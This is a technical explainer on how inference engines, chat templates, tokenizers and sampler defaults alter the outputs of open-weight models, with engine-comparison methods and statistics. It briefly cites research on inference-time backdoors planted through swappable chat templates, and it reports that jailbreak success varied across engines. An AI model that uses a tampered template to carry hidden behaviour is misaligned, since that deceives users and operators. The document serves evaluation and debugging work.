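# Inference engine, chat template and sampler settings as part of the deployed model

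## What runs when an open-weight model answers a request

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are tables of numbers, and they produce nothing until a program loads them, turns a user's message into numbers, does the arithmetic and turns the result back into text. Developers and users rarely run the same program with the same settings, so a developer's published scores usually come from a different setup than the one a company or hobbyist serves under the same model name. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it titled the accompanying document, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models. The card reports that the larger model, without tools, scored 56.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics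 competition, when one line in the system prompt (the instructions at the start of the conversation) set its reasoning level to low, and 95.8% when that line set it to high.

A checkpoint here is one exact set of weights, including the revision and the numerical format of the stored weights. The runtime configuration is everything else that affects the output: the software and its version, the prompt format, the sampler settings, and the hardware.

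### The engines

An inference engine is the software that loads a checkpoint and generates text from it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines as of January 2026. Users host 121 of them themselves; the rest are managed platforms and routers that pass requests on to other providers.

A few inference engines are common. Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, often serves as the reference implementation, the engine and settings against which people compare the others. vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy are built to serve many users at once on data-centre GPUs. llama.cpp, written in C and C++, made it practical to run models on laptops and desktops. Ollama lets users download, configure and serve a model with a few commands. MLX is Apple's library for its own chips.

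People choose the specialised engines mainly for speed. Pape and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 30B on one Nvidia H100 GPU and measured how many tokens (words or fragments of words) each engine generated per second. Transformers managed 12.3, llama.cpp 93.7, vLLM 126.9 and SGLang 137.5. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 76.3 for transformers against 107.0 for vLLM. These runs handled one request at a time. vLLM and SGLang get much of their advantage from batching, which processes several users' requests in a single pass through the model, so the figures probably understate the difference on a busy server. Operators will usually switch to an engine that is eleven times faster, so developers test on the reference implementation but few users ever reach it.

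### From messages to token IDs

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, gives an example request to Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on the base model Mistral-7B. An application sends the model a list of two messages, each a record with a role and content. The system message tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user message asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

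The model cannot take a list. All it can do is continue a sequence of tokens, and during training its developer showed it conversations in one particular format. A chat template is a small program that writes the list out as a single string in that format. For Zephyr the string consists of these pieces, in this order:

| Piece of the string | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Marker for the system role | Template |
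| Instruction to answer like a pirate | Application |
| End-of-sequence marker | Template |
| Marker for the user role | Template |
| Question about helicopters | User |
| End-of-sequence marker | Template |
| Marker for the assistant role | Template |

These structural markers are special tokens. The last one in the table is the generation prompt, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Formats differ even between models built on the same base. Mistral's own chat model shares a base with Zephyr, but its format has no role labels and puts the user's words between a pair of instruction markers.

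The chat template's location depends on how the model is packaged. A typical Hugging Face repository stores it with the tokenizer files, next to the weights. llama.cpp instead reads GGUF, a format that holds the weights, tokenizer data and template in a single file. Ollama has its own packaging recipe, the Modelfile, which Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* calls a blueprint for customised models. A Modelfile can set a template, a default system message and an invented message history that precedes the user's first message. Its templates use the syntax of the Go programming language, while most published templates use Jinja, so whoever packages a model for Ollama may have to translate the template.

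Different engines process even an untranslated template with different software. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post by a small maker of inference software, puts the template for Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines, with loops and conditions. Transformers runs such templates with the standard Python interpreter for Jinja, while llama.cpp's server uses its own interpreter. The llama.cpp library also still offers programmers an older function that ignores Jinja and hardcodes a handful of chat formats in C++, so two applications built on llama.cpp can format the same message with different code.

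Several people can change the chat template before a user's message reaches it. Model developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers then make the quantized versions that most people download, which store the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them. Replacing a template takes no special skill. Debian, the Linux distribution, documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with a new chat template or new special tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. The server's operator can also change the template. The caller may be able to as well, since the request format in vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* has a field for a different template, if the server accepts one, and another for switches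 that the template can read.

The tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens and looks up each token's ID in a fixed vocabulary. In Gemma 4, the marker that begins a sequence (BOS) has ID 2, and the markers that open and close a turn have IDs 105 and 106. Only these IDs enter the model. GGUF files carry their own copy of the vocabulary, but according to the format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, llama.cpp's tokenizer may be less accurate than the one the developer used.

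A prompt can easily end up with two BOS markers, because some chat templates add one and some tokenizers do too. Hugging Face warns that the duplicate hurts performance. In vLLM, a request field controls whether the tokenizer adds the marker, and it is off by default for chat requests and on for plain text completions. If a programmer renders the template by hand, BOS included, and sends the result as a plain completion, the model may get the marker twice unless the programmer turns the field off.

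### From token IDs to a reply

The engine now runs the forward pass. It converts each ID into a vector and sends the vectors through the model's layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The output is a list of logits, a raw score for each vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. For gpt-oss the list has 201,088 entries. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, they would get about 73% and 27%.

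The weights determine which calculation this is, and the engine's kernels determine how the machine carries it out. Kernels are low-level routines that each perform one mathematical operation on the GPU or CPU. An operator affects this step by choosing an engine version, a numerical precision and a set of optimisations, mostly through launch arguments and environment variables. Guides such as Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* list these arguments and variables.

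Nearly all inference engines use a KV cache. Inside each layer the model computes a key and a value for every token, and it needs them again for every token that follows. The engine stores them so that each new step processes only the newest token. With prefix caching, the engine also reuses stored results across requests when two prompts begin with the same tokens. vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama all do this by default, according to Pape and colleagues. The engine can reuse results only up to the first token that differs. Asimov Addendum's *Chat Templates*, a newsletter article, points out that the gpt-oss format puts the reasoning level ahead of the whole conversation, so a user who changes it 120,000 tokens in forces the engine to compute everything again.

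Next the sampler picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Otherwise the sampler reshapes the probabilities according to settings such as temperature, then draws at random. Many developers publish recommended values in a file named generation_config.json, which vLLM applies unless the operator disables it with a launch flag. Two vLLM servers with identical weights can therefore treat the same request differently because of that flag, if the request leaves the values unset. GGUF files can now carry sampler settings too, including the order in which to apply them, though many omit the order and get llama.cpp's default. Engines also add their own defaults. For example, the version of Ollama that Pape and colleagues tested penalised repeated tokens by default.

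The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and generates the next one, usually until it produces a special stop token. Engines have to check for the right one. Gemma 4 has separate markers for the end of a sequence and the end of a turn, so an engine that checks only for the former may keep generating past the end of the answer. Modelfiles can list stop strings, and an example for Llama 3 in Ollama's documentation has four. A vLLM request can add stop tokens or tell the engine to ignore the end-of-sequence marker. Generation also stops when it reaches a length limit. Pape and colleagues allowed ordinary models 2,048 output tokens and reasoning models 32,768; a reasoning model under the smaller limit might well run out of tokens before it got to its answer.

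A parser then turns the engine's raw output into the reply by removing the special tokens, separating the model's reasoning from its answer, and converting any request to run a tool into structured data that the application can act on. Models write tool requests in different formats. For example, Qwen3 uses a JSON object, while its successor Qwen3.5 uses nested tags. GGUF has no field that describes the format, so, as NobodyWho complains, each engine's programmers rush to write a new parser whenever a new model comes out.

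Zephyr answered that humans cannot eat helicopters and called the user "Matey". If the conversation continues, the application sends all of it back, including earlier replies, and the template formats everything again. A parser that leaves the model's reasoning mixed in with its answer will therefore put that reasoning into every later prompt. OpenAI instructs people who deploy gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from past assistant turns.

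### Three kinds of difference

Two setups running nominally the same model can give different answers because their prompts or settings differ, because they round the same computation differently, or because someone deliberately approximated a computation. These causes need very different fixes, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

Prompts and sampler settings are the easiest to check, because token IDs and sampler values can be compared exactly. Mismatches in them also seem to do the most damage. Pape and colleagues traced several of their largest score gaps to defaults of this kind, including a BOS marker that Ollama put in front of the prompt even when they had formatted the prompt themselves and asked Ollama to pass it through raw. Users can usually correct such a default once they find it.

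Rounding differences are harder to remove. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the kernel, the batch size and whether part of the prompt came from a cache. Usually the same token still ranks first. But when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them, and the texts may then diverge completely because each token depends on those before it. Pape and colleagues looked for a single layer responsible for the differences and found none, and no one optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. An operator can measure this effect but would have to give up much of the engine's speed to remove it.

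Approximation means knowingly replacing the original computation with one that takes less compute or memory, for example by cutting the weights to four bits or compressing the KV cache. The engine comparison by Pape and colleagues excludes most such approximations because they loaded every model in 16-bit precision. Whether a low-precision file counts as an approximation depends on what the developer released. OpenAI did the last stage of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights in a 4.25-bit-per-parameter format, so running the model in that format is faithful to the original, but converting it to another four-bit format is not. For a model released in 16 bits, a four-bit GGUF is an approximation and, strictly, a different checkpoint. The GGUF naming convention includes a field for the encoding, so the file name often shows this even when the model's name does not.

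## Comparing inference engines on one set of weights

To measure how an engine affects a model's output, an evaluator runs one checkpoint through two engines and keeps everything else the same. Most of the work is in matching the settings, because engines apply defaults that the evaluator did not request. If the evaluator misses one, the comparison measures the effect of that default.

### Holding everything else fixed

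The evaluator should load the same revision of the weights in the same numerical format in every engine, and run every engine on the same GPU model. Comparisons that include llama.cpp or Ollama normally require converting the weights to GGUF, and converting the original weights directly is safer than downloading a ready-made file. Pape and colleagues used 16-bit floating-point (FP16) weights throughout because some engines do not support 32-bit weights.

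Next, the evaluator renders the prompt outside the engine by applying the developer's chat template with the original tokenizer. The result is best sent as token IDs, if the engine accepts them, because the engine may add a BOS marker to a string.

The first runs should use greedy decoding (temperature 0), which removes the random draw. A repetition penalty can still change the output at temperature 0, because it lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared and the engine applies it before picking the highest logit. The evaluator has to set the penalty to 1.0, its neutral value. Output limits and stop tokens also need to match across engines, and each engine should handle one request at a time, since batching can change the rounding.

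It also helps to know how much one engine's results vary between identical runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions in vLLM, then repeated the same command. On the second run, 1.31% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A well-matched switch from vLLM to transformers changed 2.76%, about twice as many, and moving from one type of Nvidia GPU to another changed 2.73%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 42.43% for vLLM and 42.51% for transformers.

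After establishing that baseline, the evaluator relaxes one condition at a time, in this order: prefix caching, larger batches, the developer's sampler settings, the production hardware, and the engine's own handling of the template. If two change at once, the evaluator can't tell which one affected the score. The last configuration should be the one users will get.

### Four measures

In the table below, N is the number of test questions, and the reference is usually transformers.

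| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | (engine's right answers − reference's right answers) / N |
| Disagreement rate | (questions where the two final answers differ) / N |
| First differing token | k, the position where the two outputs first differ; as a share, k / (length of the longer output) |
| Log-probability error | √[ Σ (log pₜ − log qₜ)² / m ], summed over the m tokens before the outputs differ |

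In the last row, pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities that the engine and the reference give to the top-ranked token at step t.

The accuracy gap between two engines can be zero even when many answers differ, because questions that went from right to wrong cancel those that went from wrong to right. The disagreement rate counts both kinds of change, as well as questions where both answers were wrong but different. Neither measure detects changes in wording that leave the final answer the same, which are common. In the book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM with prefix caching on and off. The text differed on 47% of maths questions, but only about 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Verma recommends reporting all four combinations of right and wrong, with text differences in a separate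 column.

The position of the first differing token can help identify the cause. If outputs diverge within a few tokens on most questions, the prompts or settings probably differ, while divergence after hundreds of tokens looks more like rounding. In tests by Pape and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama diverged from the reference as early as the twelfth token on one benchmark.

The log-probability error is measured only up to the point where the two engines' outputs split, because after that the engines are processing different text. An error of 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 10% in a token's probability, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Pape and colleagues found errors below 0.01 for most engines and larger errors for reasoning models.

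### How far apart engines score

Pape and colleagues followed the procedure above closely. They compared vLLM 0.10.2, SGLang 0.5.2, LMDeploy 0.10.1, Ollama 0.13.5 and llama.cpp (run through a Python package, version 0.3.16) with transformers 4.57.0. Of their five models, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B answer directly, while Qwen3 Thinking 30B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B write out their reasoning first. The last is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1.

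The researchers tested the models on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school-level maths problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They ran everything on a single H100 GPU, one request at a time, with greedy decoding and prompts they had rendered themselves. They repeated each configuration with twelve random seeds, which should not affect greedy decoding. The results mostly stayed the same across seeds, but vLLM's GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.56 points.

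This table gives the difference between the best and worst of the six implementations, in points:

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

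The largest gap is 16.60 points, between transformers at 78.47% and Ollama at 61.87%. On the same model and benchmark, llama.cpp and SGLang scored 78.24% and vLLM 78.32%, all within a quarter of a point of transformers, while LMDeploy scored 73.54%. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Ollama scored 74.30% and the other five implementations scored between 83.85% and 84.53%. Most engines agree closely on GSM8K and one or two are far off, which suggests a specific mistake in the outliers.

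With the DeepSeek model, Ollama also gave a different final answer from transformers on 27.37% of GSM8K questions (361), and its GPQA outputs were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average. The share of jailbreak prompts that worked on the model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one setting at a time on three of the models, testing each change on GSM8K and GPQA. One of the two defaults with the biggest effects was Ollama's extra BOS marker. Removing it raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.35 for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy added the same marker for the DeepSeek model only, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.70 points to 78.24%, level with llama.cpp and SGLang. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no BOS marker.

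The other default was Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1. Setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points, but Llama's by only 1.67. A worked maths solution has to repeat numbers and phrases from earlier lines, so the penalty will hurt accuracy more the longer the model reasons. Pape and colleagues report each correction separately. For the DeepSeek model the two gains add up to 19.02 points, more than the whole gap to the reference, so they must overlap, and we can't tell how close Ollama would come with both fixed. For Llama they add up to 10.01 points against a gap of 9.93, so the defaults seem to account for nearly all of it.

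The numerical settings had smaller effects. Turning off prefix caching moved GSM8K scores by about a point at most. On GPQA, it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Disabling CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays to save time, moved GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points. When two tokens have exactly the same FP16 logit, PyTorch picks the one with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's parallel search picks whichever happens to finish first. Patching LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points but did not change Llama's. Even where one of these changes left accuracy exactly the same, some individual answers changed.

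These experiments leave some gaps unexplained. Qwen3 30B, which was not one of the three models in the ablations, scored 45.45% on GPQA in transformers and 40.15% in vLLM, a difference of about ten questions.

Pape and colleagues also checked whether their setup had caused the spread. On a different GPU, the L40, the largest GSM8K gap was 17.21 points. Sampling at temperature 0.7 gave nearly the same gaps as greedy decoding. This is reassuring because the headline result used greedy decoding, which can make the DeepSeek model repeat itself. With batches of four, the largest gap among the four implementations that support batching was 4.55 points. Almost all of that gap comes from LMDeploy, and it is about the size of LMDeploy's BOS effect.

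### Whether a gap is more than chance

The researchers also asked whether changing the engine can change how models rank. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in transformers. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model swapped places. In transformers, the percentages correspond to 71 correct answers out of 198 for Qwen3 4B and 66 for the DeepSeek model. In LMDeploy, they correspond to 70 and 71, so the DeepSeek model led by one question. The reversal disappears when LMDeploy breaks ties the same way as PyTorch, with Qwen3 4B getting 69 right and the DeepSeek model 64.

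Repeating a greedy run with twelve seeds on the same 198 questions shows how stable the engine is, but a standard deviation of zero across those runs does not indicate whether the result would hold on another set of questions.

A paired test is the right tool here because both engines answer the same questions. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let b be the number of questions that the reference got right and the engine got wrong, and c the number that went the other way. The questions on which both were right or both were wrong drop out. If the engine is no worse than the reference, each changed question is equally likely to land in b or c, like a coin toss. With n = b + c, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in n tosses:

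p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model answered 1,035 of 1,319 questions correctly with Transformers and 816 with Ollama. If b is the number of questions only Transformers got right and c the number only Ollama got right, then b − c = 219. Pape and colleagues do not report b and c, but the two engines gave different answers to 361 questions, so b + c is at most 361. The least lopsided split that fits is b = 290 and c = 71. If chance alone decided which engine was right on each of those 361 questions, b would average about 180 with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 290 is more than eleven standard deviations too high. A smaller b + c would make the split even more lopsided, so chance cannot explain Ollama's lower score.

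For vLLM, by contrast, the same arithmetic gives little evidence of a difference. vLLM got 1,033 questions right, two fewer than transformers. The evidence would be strongest if only two questions changed, both from right to wrong (b = 2, c = 0), but that is as likely as two heads in two tosses, a probability of 1/4. If more questions changed, the evidence would be weaker.

LMDeploy answered 970 questions correctly, 65 fewer than the reference engine, transformers. The scores alone are enough to establish that this difference is statistically significant. LMDeploy got 349 questions wrong, so b, the number that only transformers got right, cannot exceed 349. Transformers got 284 wrong, so c, the number that only LMDeploy got right, cannot exceed 284. Even if the two engines never failed on the same question, which is implausible, the p-value would be below 0.01.

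On small benchmarks, a single question can change the p-value much more. On GPQA, LMDeploy answered five more questions correctly than transformers with the DeepSeek model. If only five questions changed, all in LMDeploy's favour, the p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. If seven changed, six in LMDeploy's favour and one against, the lead would still be five questions but the p-value would be 0.06.

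Treating the two scores as independent samples would hide real differences. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a model with about 50% accuracy and 10% of results changing, this mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Comparing the scores question by question also saves money, because questions whose results never change add no information and can be dropped. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 exam questions in MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those cuts the test almost in half and keeps most of the questions whose results change when someone alters the model.

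Testing five engines on five models and four benchmarks makes 100 comparisons with the reference, and at a 5% threshold about five of them would look significant by chance even if the engines performed identically. An evaluator should correct for this or choose the important comparison before seeing the scores.

### When prompts and defaults vary too

Most people do not render their own prompts or set every sampler value. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, measured the results such users get. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, in five frameworks: transformers called directly, which served as the reference; the "pipeline" wrapper in transformers; LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications, on top of that wrapper; vLLM; and Ollama. The first four loaded identical 16-bit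 weights. Ollama loaded its own 16-bit GGUF version, so its results include any effect of the conversion.

The six benchmarks covered factual knowledge and social bias. Each framework ran in four generation modes:

- **Deterministic:** greedy decoding with up to 256 new tokens.
- **Fix:** sampling with the same temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty and length limit everywhere.
- **Token=256:** the same length limit, with each framework's own defaults for the rest.
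- **Default:** each framework's own defaults for everything.

This table gives the average distance from the reference in deterministic mode, across 14 metrics on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same engine and weights as the reference, so Llama's 4.9-point difference must come from how LangChain handles the prompt. That is nearly as large as the difference with Ollama, which combines prompt handling with a different engine and converted weights. Gemma's results barely changed in any setup. With the other modes included, Llama's verdicts changed on more than 5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, in 14 of the 16 combinations of framework and mode, compared with 4 of 16 for Gemma.

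vLLM's result is odd. It matched the reference almost perfectly on two models and differed on Qwen, significantly so on 10 of 11 metrics. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels. But their own table of defaults suggests a simpler explanation. Qwen is the only one of the three whose published settings include a repetition penalty of 1.1, which transformers picks up automatically, while the vLLM interface they used defaults to 1.0. Their description of deterministic mode lists the temperature, the seed and the length limit, and does not mention the penalty. If they left it unset, the two frameworks decoded Qwen under different rules, and only Qwen. They did not test this, so it remains a guess, but it fits the pattern better than a kernel difference that spares Llama and Gemma.

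Masoudian and colleagues summarized the effect of the framework by computing the variance of the five frameworks' scores for each model and benchmark, then averaging over all the pairs. The average variance was 0.00074 in deterministic mode, 0.00112 when sampling with matched settings, 0.00118 with everything but the length left at its default, and 0.00190 with full defaults. The first figure is 39% of the last, and they attribute that share of the variation under default settings to the framework itself.

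They call this a sequential attribution, not an exact causal decomposition. Each mode adds one source of variation to the previous mode, and they attribute the resulting increase to that source. This would be exact if the sources were independent. But a framework whose prompt leaves the model less certain will probably also be more sensitive to temperature, so part of the increase would be due to both together. Adding the sources in a different order would divide the total differently. The 39% also includes the effects of LangChain's prompt changes and Ollama's file conversion, so it is not the share due to kernels or rounding. It comes from models of about a billion parameters giving mostly short answers, and is weak evidence about a 30B model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

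One of their controls, the pipeline wrapper, is also hard to interpret. In deterministic mode it matched the reference on all 33 comparisons, as expected, since it calls the same model object. Under default settings it differed significantly on 19. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to different default parameters, but their table lists identical defaults for the wrapper and the reference. The significance counts for the sampling modes are somewhat suspect until someone explains those 19 differences.

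Neither study includes MLX, and there seems to be no published controlled comparison of its outputs with another engine's. Existing work on Apple hardware focuses on speed. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) compares MLX with Ollama, llama.cpp and two others, and reports that MLX was the fastest at about 230 tokens per second. *Benchmarking On-Device Machine Learning on Apple Silicon with MLX* (2025) times MLX against PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU.

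### Locating the cause

When two engines disagree, the quickest and most exact checks should come first, because a mismatch in an early step makes every later measurement meaningless. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which an inference engine writes answers and a separate training program scores them again, so the two have to assign the same probabilities. It similarly separates mismatches in engine arithmetic, in sampling and reporting, and in the token sequence itself, and gives each a different fix. For an engine comparison, the order is as follows.

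**Token IDs.** The evaluator prints the list of IDs that each engine feeds to the model and looks for the first difference. A string comparison can miss an extra BOS marker that the engine adds after tokenizing. Output IDs are also worth saving, because retokenizing the generated text does not always give the original sequence.

**Sampler.** If the IDs match, the evaluator compares the settings each engine actually applied, including those the request left out. Penalties and tie-breaking both affect the output under greedy decoding, as the Ollama and LMDeploy results show. The evaluator has to read these settings from the running engine, because its documentation may describe another version.

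**Parser.** The next check compares the engines' raw outputs, before either engine strips markers or separates the reasoning from the answer. If the raw outputs match but the scores differ, the problem is in the parsing or in the benchmark's code for extracting answers. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K with three different extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

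**Log-probabilities.** The evaluator can now check whether the engines compute different numbers by having both score the same finished output and subtracting one log-probability from the other at every token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares identical Qwen3-8B weights in an inference engine and a training program. The engine had written a sentence beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Both programs gave most tokens nearly the same score. At the word "that", however, the training program ranked a colon and a line break first, so under greedy decoding it would have written something else from there on. In a separate experiment on a smaller Qwen model, the average difference was small, but the largest was close to 1.0, which makes the token almost three times as probable in one program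 as in the other.

Averaging the log-probability differences can hide the tokens that matter, so the evaluator should also look at the largest differences. A few large differences where two tokens were nearly tied suggest ordinary rounding. Large differences from the first token onwards suggest a bad weight conversion or an undetected prompt mismatch. Both engines must also report the same quantity. Some engines report log-probabilities after top-p has removed the unlikely tokens and rescaled the rest, and these will differ from raw log-probabilities even when the arithmetic is identical.

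The last and most laborious step is to record the model's internal values after each layer in both engines and find where they diverge. Some difference is normal. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), vLLM merges the three projections at the start of each attention step into one operation, while transformers may run them separately, so the two round at different points. A sudden jump in the difference at one layer would point to a bug in that layer's code. Pape and colleagues looked for such a jump and did not find one.

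An evaluator who suspects that kernels explain the difference between two engines can test this by running both with the same kernels. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that vLLM and FSDP, a PyTorch library for training across several GPUs, gave different token probabilities for Qwen3-8B. When both used the same custom kernels, the probabilities were identical to the last bit.

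Running the same weights in a second engine sometimes shows whether the engine or the weights caused a drop in score. Kübler and colleagues tested a four-bit quantized version of Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 17.70% in vLLM, against 57.15% for the original model. A spot check of the same file in transformers showed a much smaller drop. They concluded that vLLM probably had a bug and that the four-bit weights did not cause most of the loss.

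## Checking the prompt the model receives

When two engines disagree, the first check is to compare the token IDs that the developer's chat template and the engine produce for the same messages.

### Comparing the two lists

To get the reference list of token IDs, the evaluator loads the developer's tokenizer in transformers and applies the chat template with the generation prompt turned on. Transformers can return the IDs directly or return text to tokenize later. Hugging Face recommends returning the IDs directly as the safer option because it avoids a duplicate BOS token. A programmer who needs the text first can avoid the duplicate by setting `add_special_tokens` to false when tokenizing it.

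The other list of token IDs has to come from the running engine. The vLLM and llama.cpp servers both have an endpoint that returns them. If an engine doesn't return the IDs, the evaluator can still compare lengths, because most servers report the number of prompt tokens with each reply.

A single greeting is a poor test because even a badly simplified template can usually format one. The test conversations should include one without a system message, one with two system messages, one with earlier replies that contain reasoning, and one where a message's content is a list of parts.

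A Hugging Face user posted a faulty list of token IDs in the thread *two BOS token id is right?*. The list encodes a prompt for Meta's Llama 3 family with the user message "Hello!". The table compares it with the correct list and with a version that lacks the generation prompt.

| Prompt | Number of IDs | First three IDs | Last four IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 | 128000, 128006, 9125 | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 |
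| Doubled BOS (as posted) | 38 | 128000, 128000, 128006 | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 |
| No generation prompt | 33 | 128000, 128006, 9125 | 271, 9906, 0, 128009 |

The BOS marker is 128000. The IDs 128006 and 128007 enclose a role name, and 9125 and 78191 stand for "system" and "assistant". A blank line is 271, "Hello!" is 9906 followed by 0, and 128009 ends a turn. Most of the other IDs belong to a system turn that the Llama template adds automatically, which contains two dates.

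The user's program rendered the template as text and then tokenized that text with default settings, which added the second BOS. A position-by-position comparison would flag nearly every ID after the first, because the extra token shifts them by one position. Deleting one BOS token (ID 128000) and comparing again shows no other differences.

In the last row, the user's turn has ended and nothing marks whose turn comes next. The model has to generate the four missing tokens before it can answer. It may get them right, or it may open another user turn and write both sides of the conversation. Some formats have no generation prompt. In the older Mistral chat format, the reply directly follows the marker that closes the user's instruction, so the option has no effect.

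Another user in the thread removed the BOS marker from the template and noticed no real change in performance. That impression is weak evidence against the loss of about eight points that Pape and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

Engines have had the same bug in their own code. nike00811 (2025), in *[Bugfix] llm.chat bos token duplicate* traced a doubled BOS marker to vLLM's Python interface, where the chat method rendered the conversation as text and passed it to another method, which tokenized it and added a second BOS. llama.cpp has code that removes duplicates, but it relied on input parameters that could differ from the template's, and when they did, both markers stayed in. The commit *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* made it use the template's values instead.

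The comparison is harder for fine-tuned models. irvingjr points out in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* that the supervised trainer in TRL, a common fine-tuning library, also told the tokenizer to add special tokens. Training a model that way may have put two BOS markers in every example. For such a model, the right reference is the token list that the training program produced, which the published template may not reproduce.

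### Why the engine reports no error

A language model accepts any list of token IDs from its vocabulary, and the engine has no record of the sequences used in training, so the server returns a reply and a success code even when the prompt is malformed. In *Troubleshooting Inference*, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, lists gibberish, repetition and replies that never end as symptoms of a bad export. It names a wrong chat template as the most common cause. Milder faults produce fluent text that is slightly worse, and only a benchmark would reveal them.

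llama.cpp does check for one fault. JohannesGaessler (2024), a contributor to the project, added a warning for prompts that start with two BOS markers, which he called "almost always going to be user error". The warning is only a line in the log, and the engine carries on. A user who had loaded a quantized Llama 3 file posted that line in *about bos token* and asked what to do about it.

The wrong format lowers quality because chat training ties the model's behavior to the tokens of one format. The training data contains many good answers after the assistant marker, while any other string is followed by whatever came after it in the pretraining data, if it appeared there at all. If a marker isn't a single token in a model's vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary fragments, which the model treats like part of the user's message. Hugging Face states that the wrong control tokens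 would make Mistral's chat model and Zephyr perform drastically worse, but gives no figures.

### Which template the engine uses

An engine often has several templates available: the developer's, one inside a GGUF file, one in its own code and one from the operator. This table shows which one it normally uses.

| Engine | Template it uses by default | How an operator replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | The one stored with the tokenizer | Passes another when applying the template |
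| vLLM | The one in the model's repository | Names a file with `--chat-template` at launch |
| llama.cpp server | The one in the GGUF file | Names a file with `--chat-template-file` at launch |
| Ollama | The one in the model's package, or for some models a formatter in Ollama's own code | Writes a new Modelfile |
| LMDeploy | A built-in one, chosen by model name | Selects another by name |

If the llama.cpp server cannot parse the template in a GGUF file, it falls back to ChatML, a general-purpose format that Qwen and several other model families use. This rule, which ochafik added in *tool-call*, keeps the server running, but a model trained on another format then receives markers that were not in its training data.

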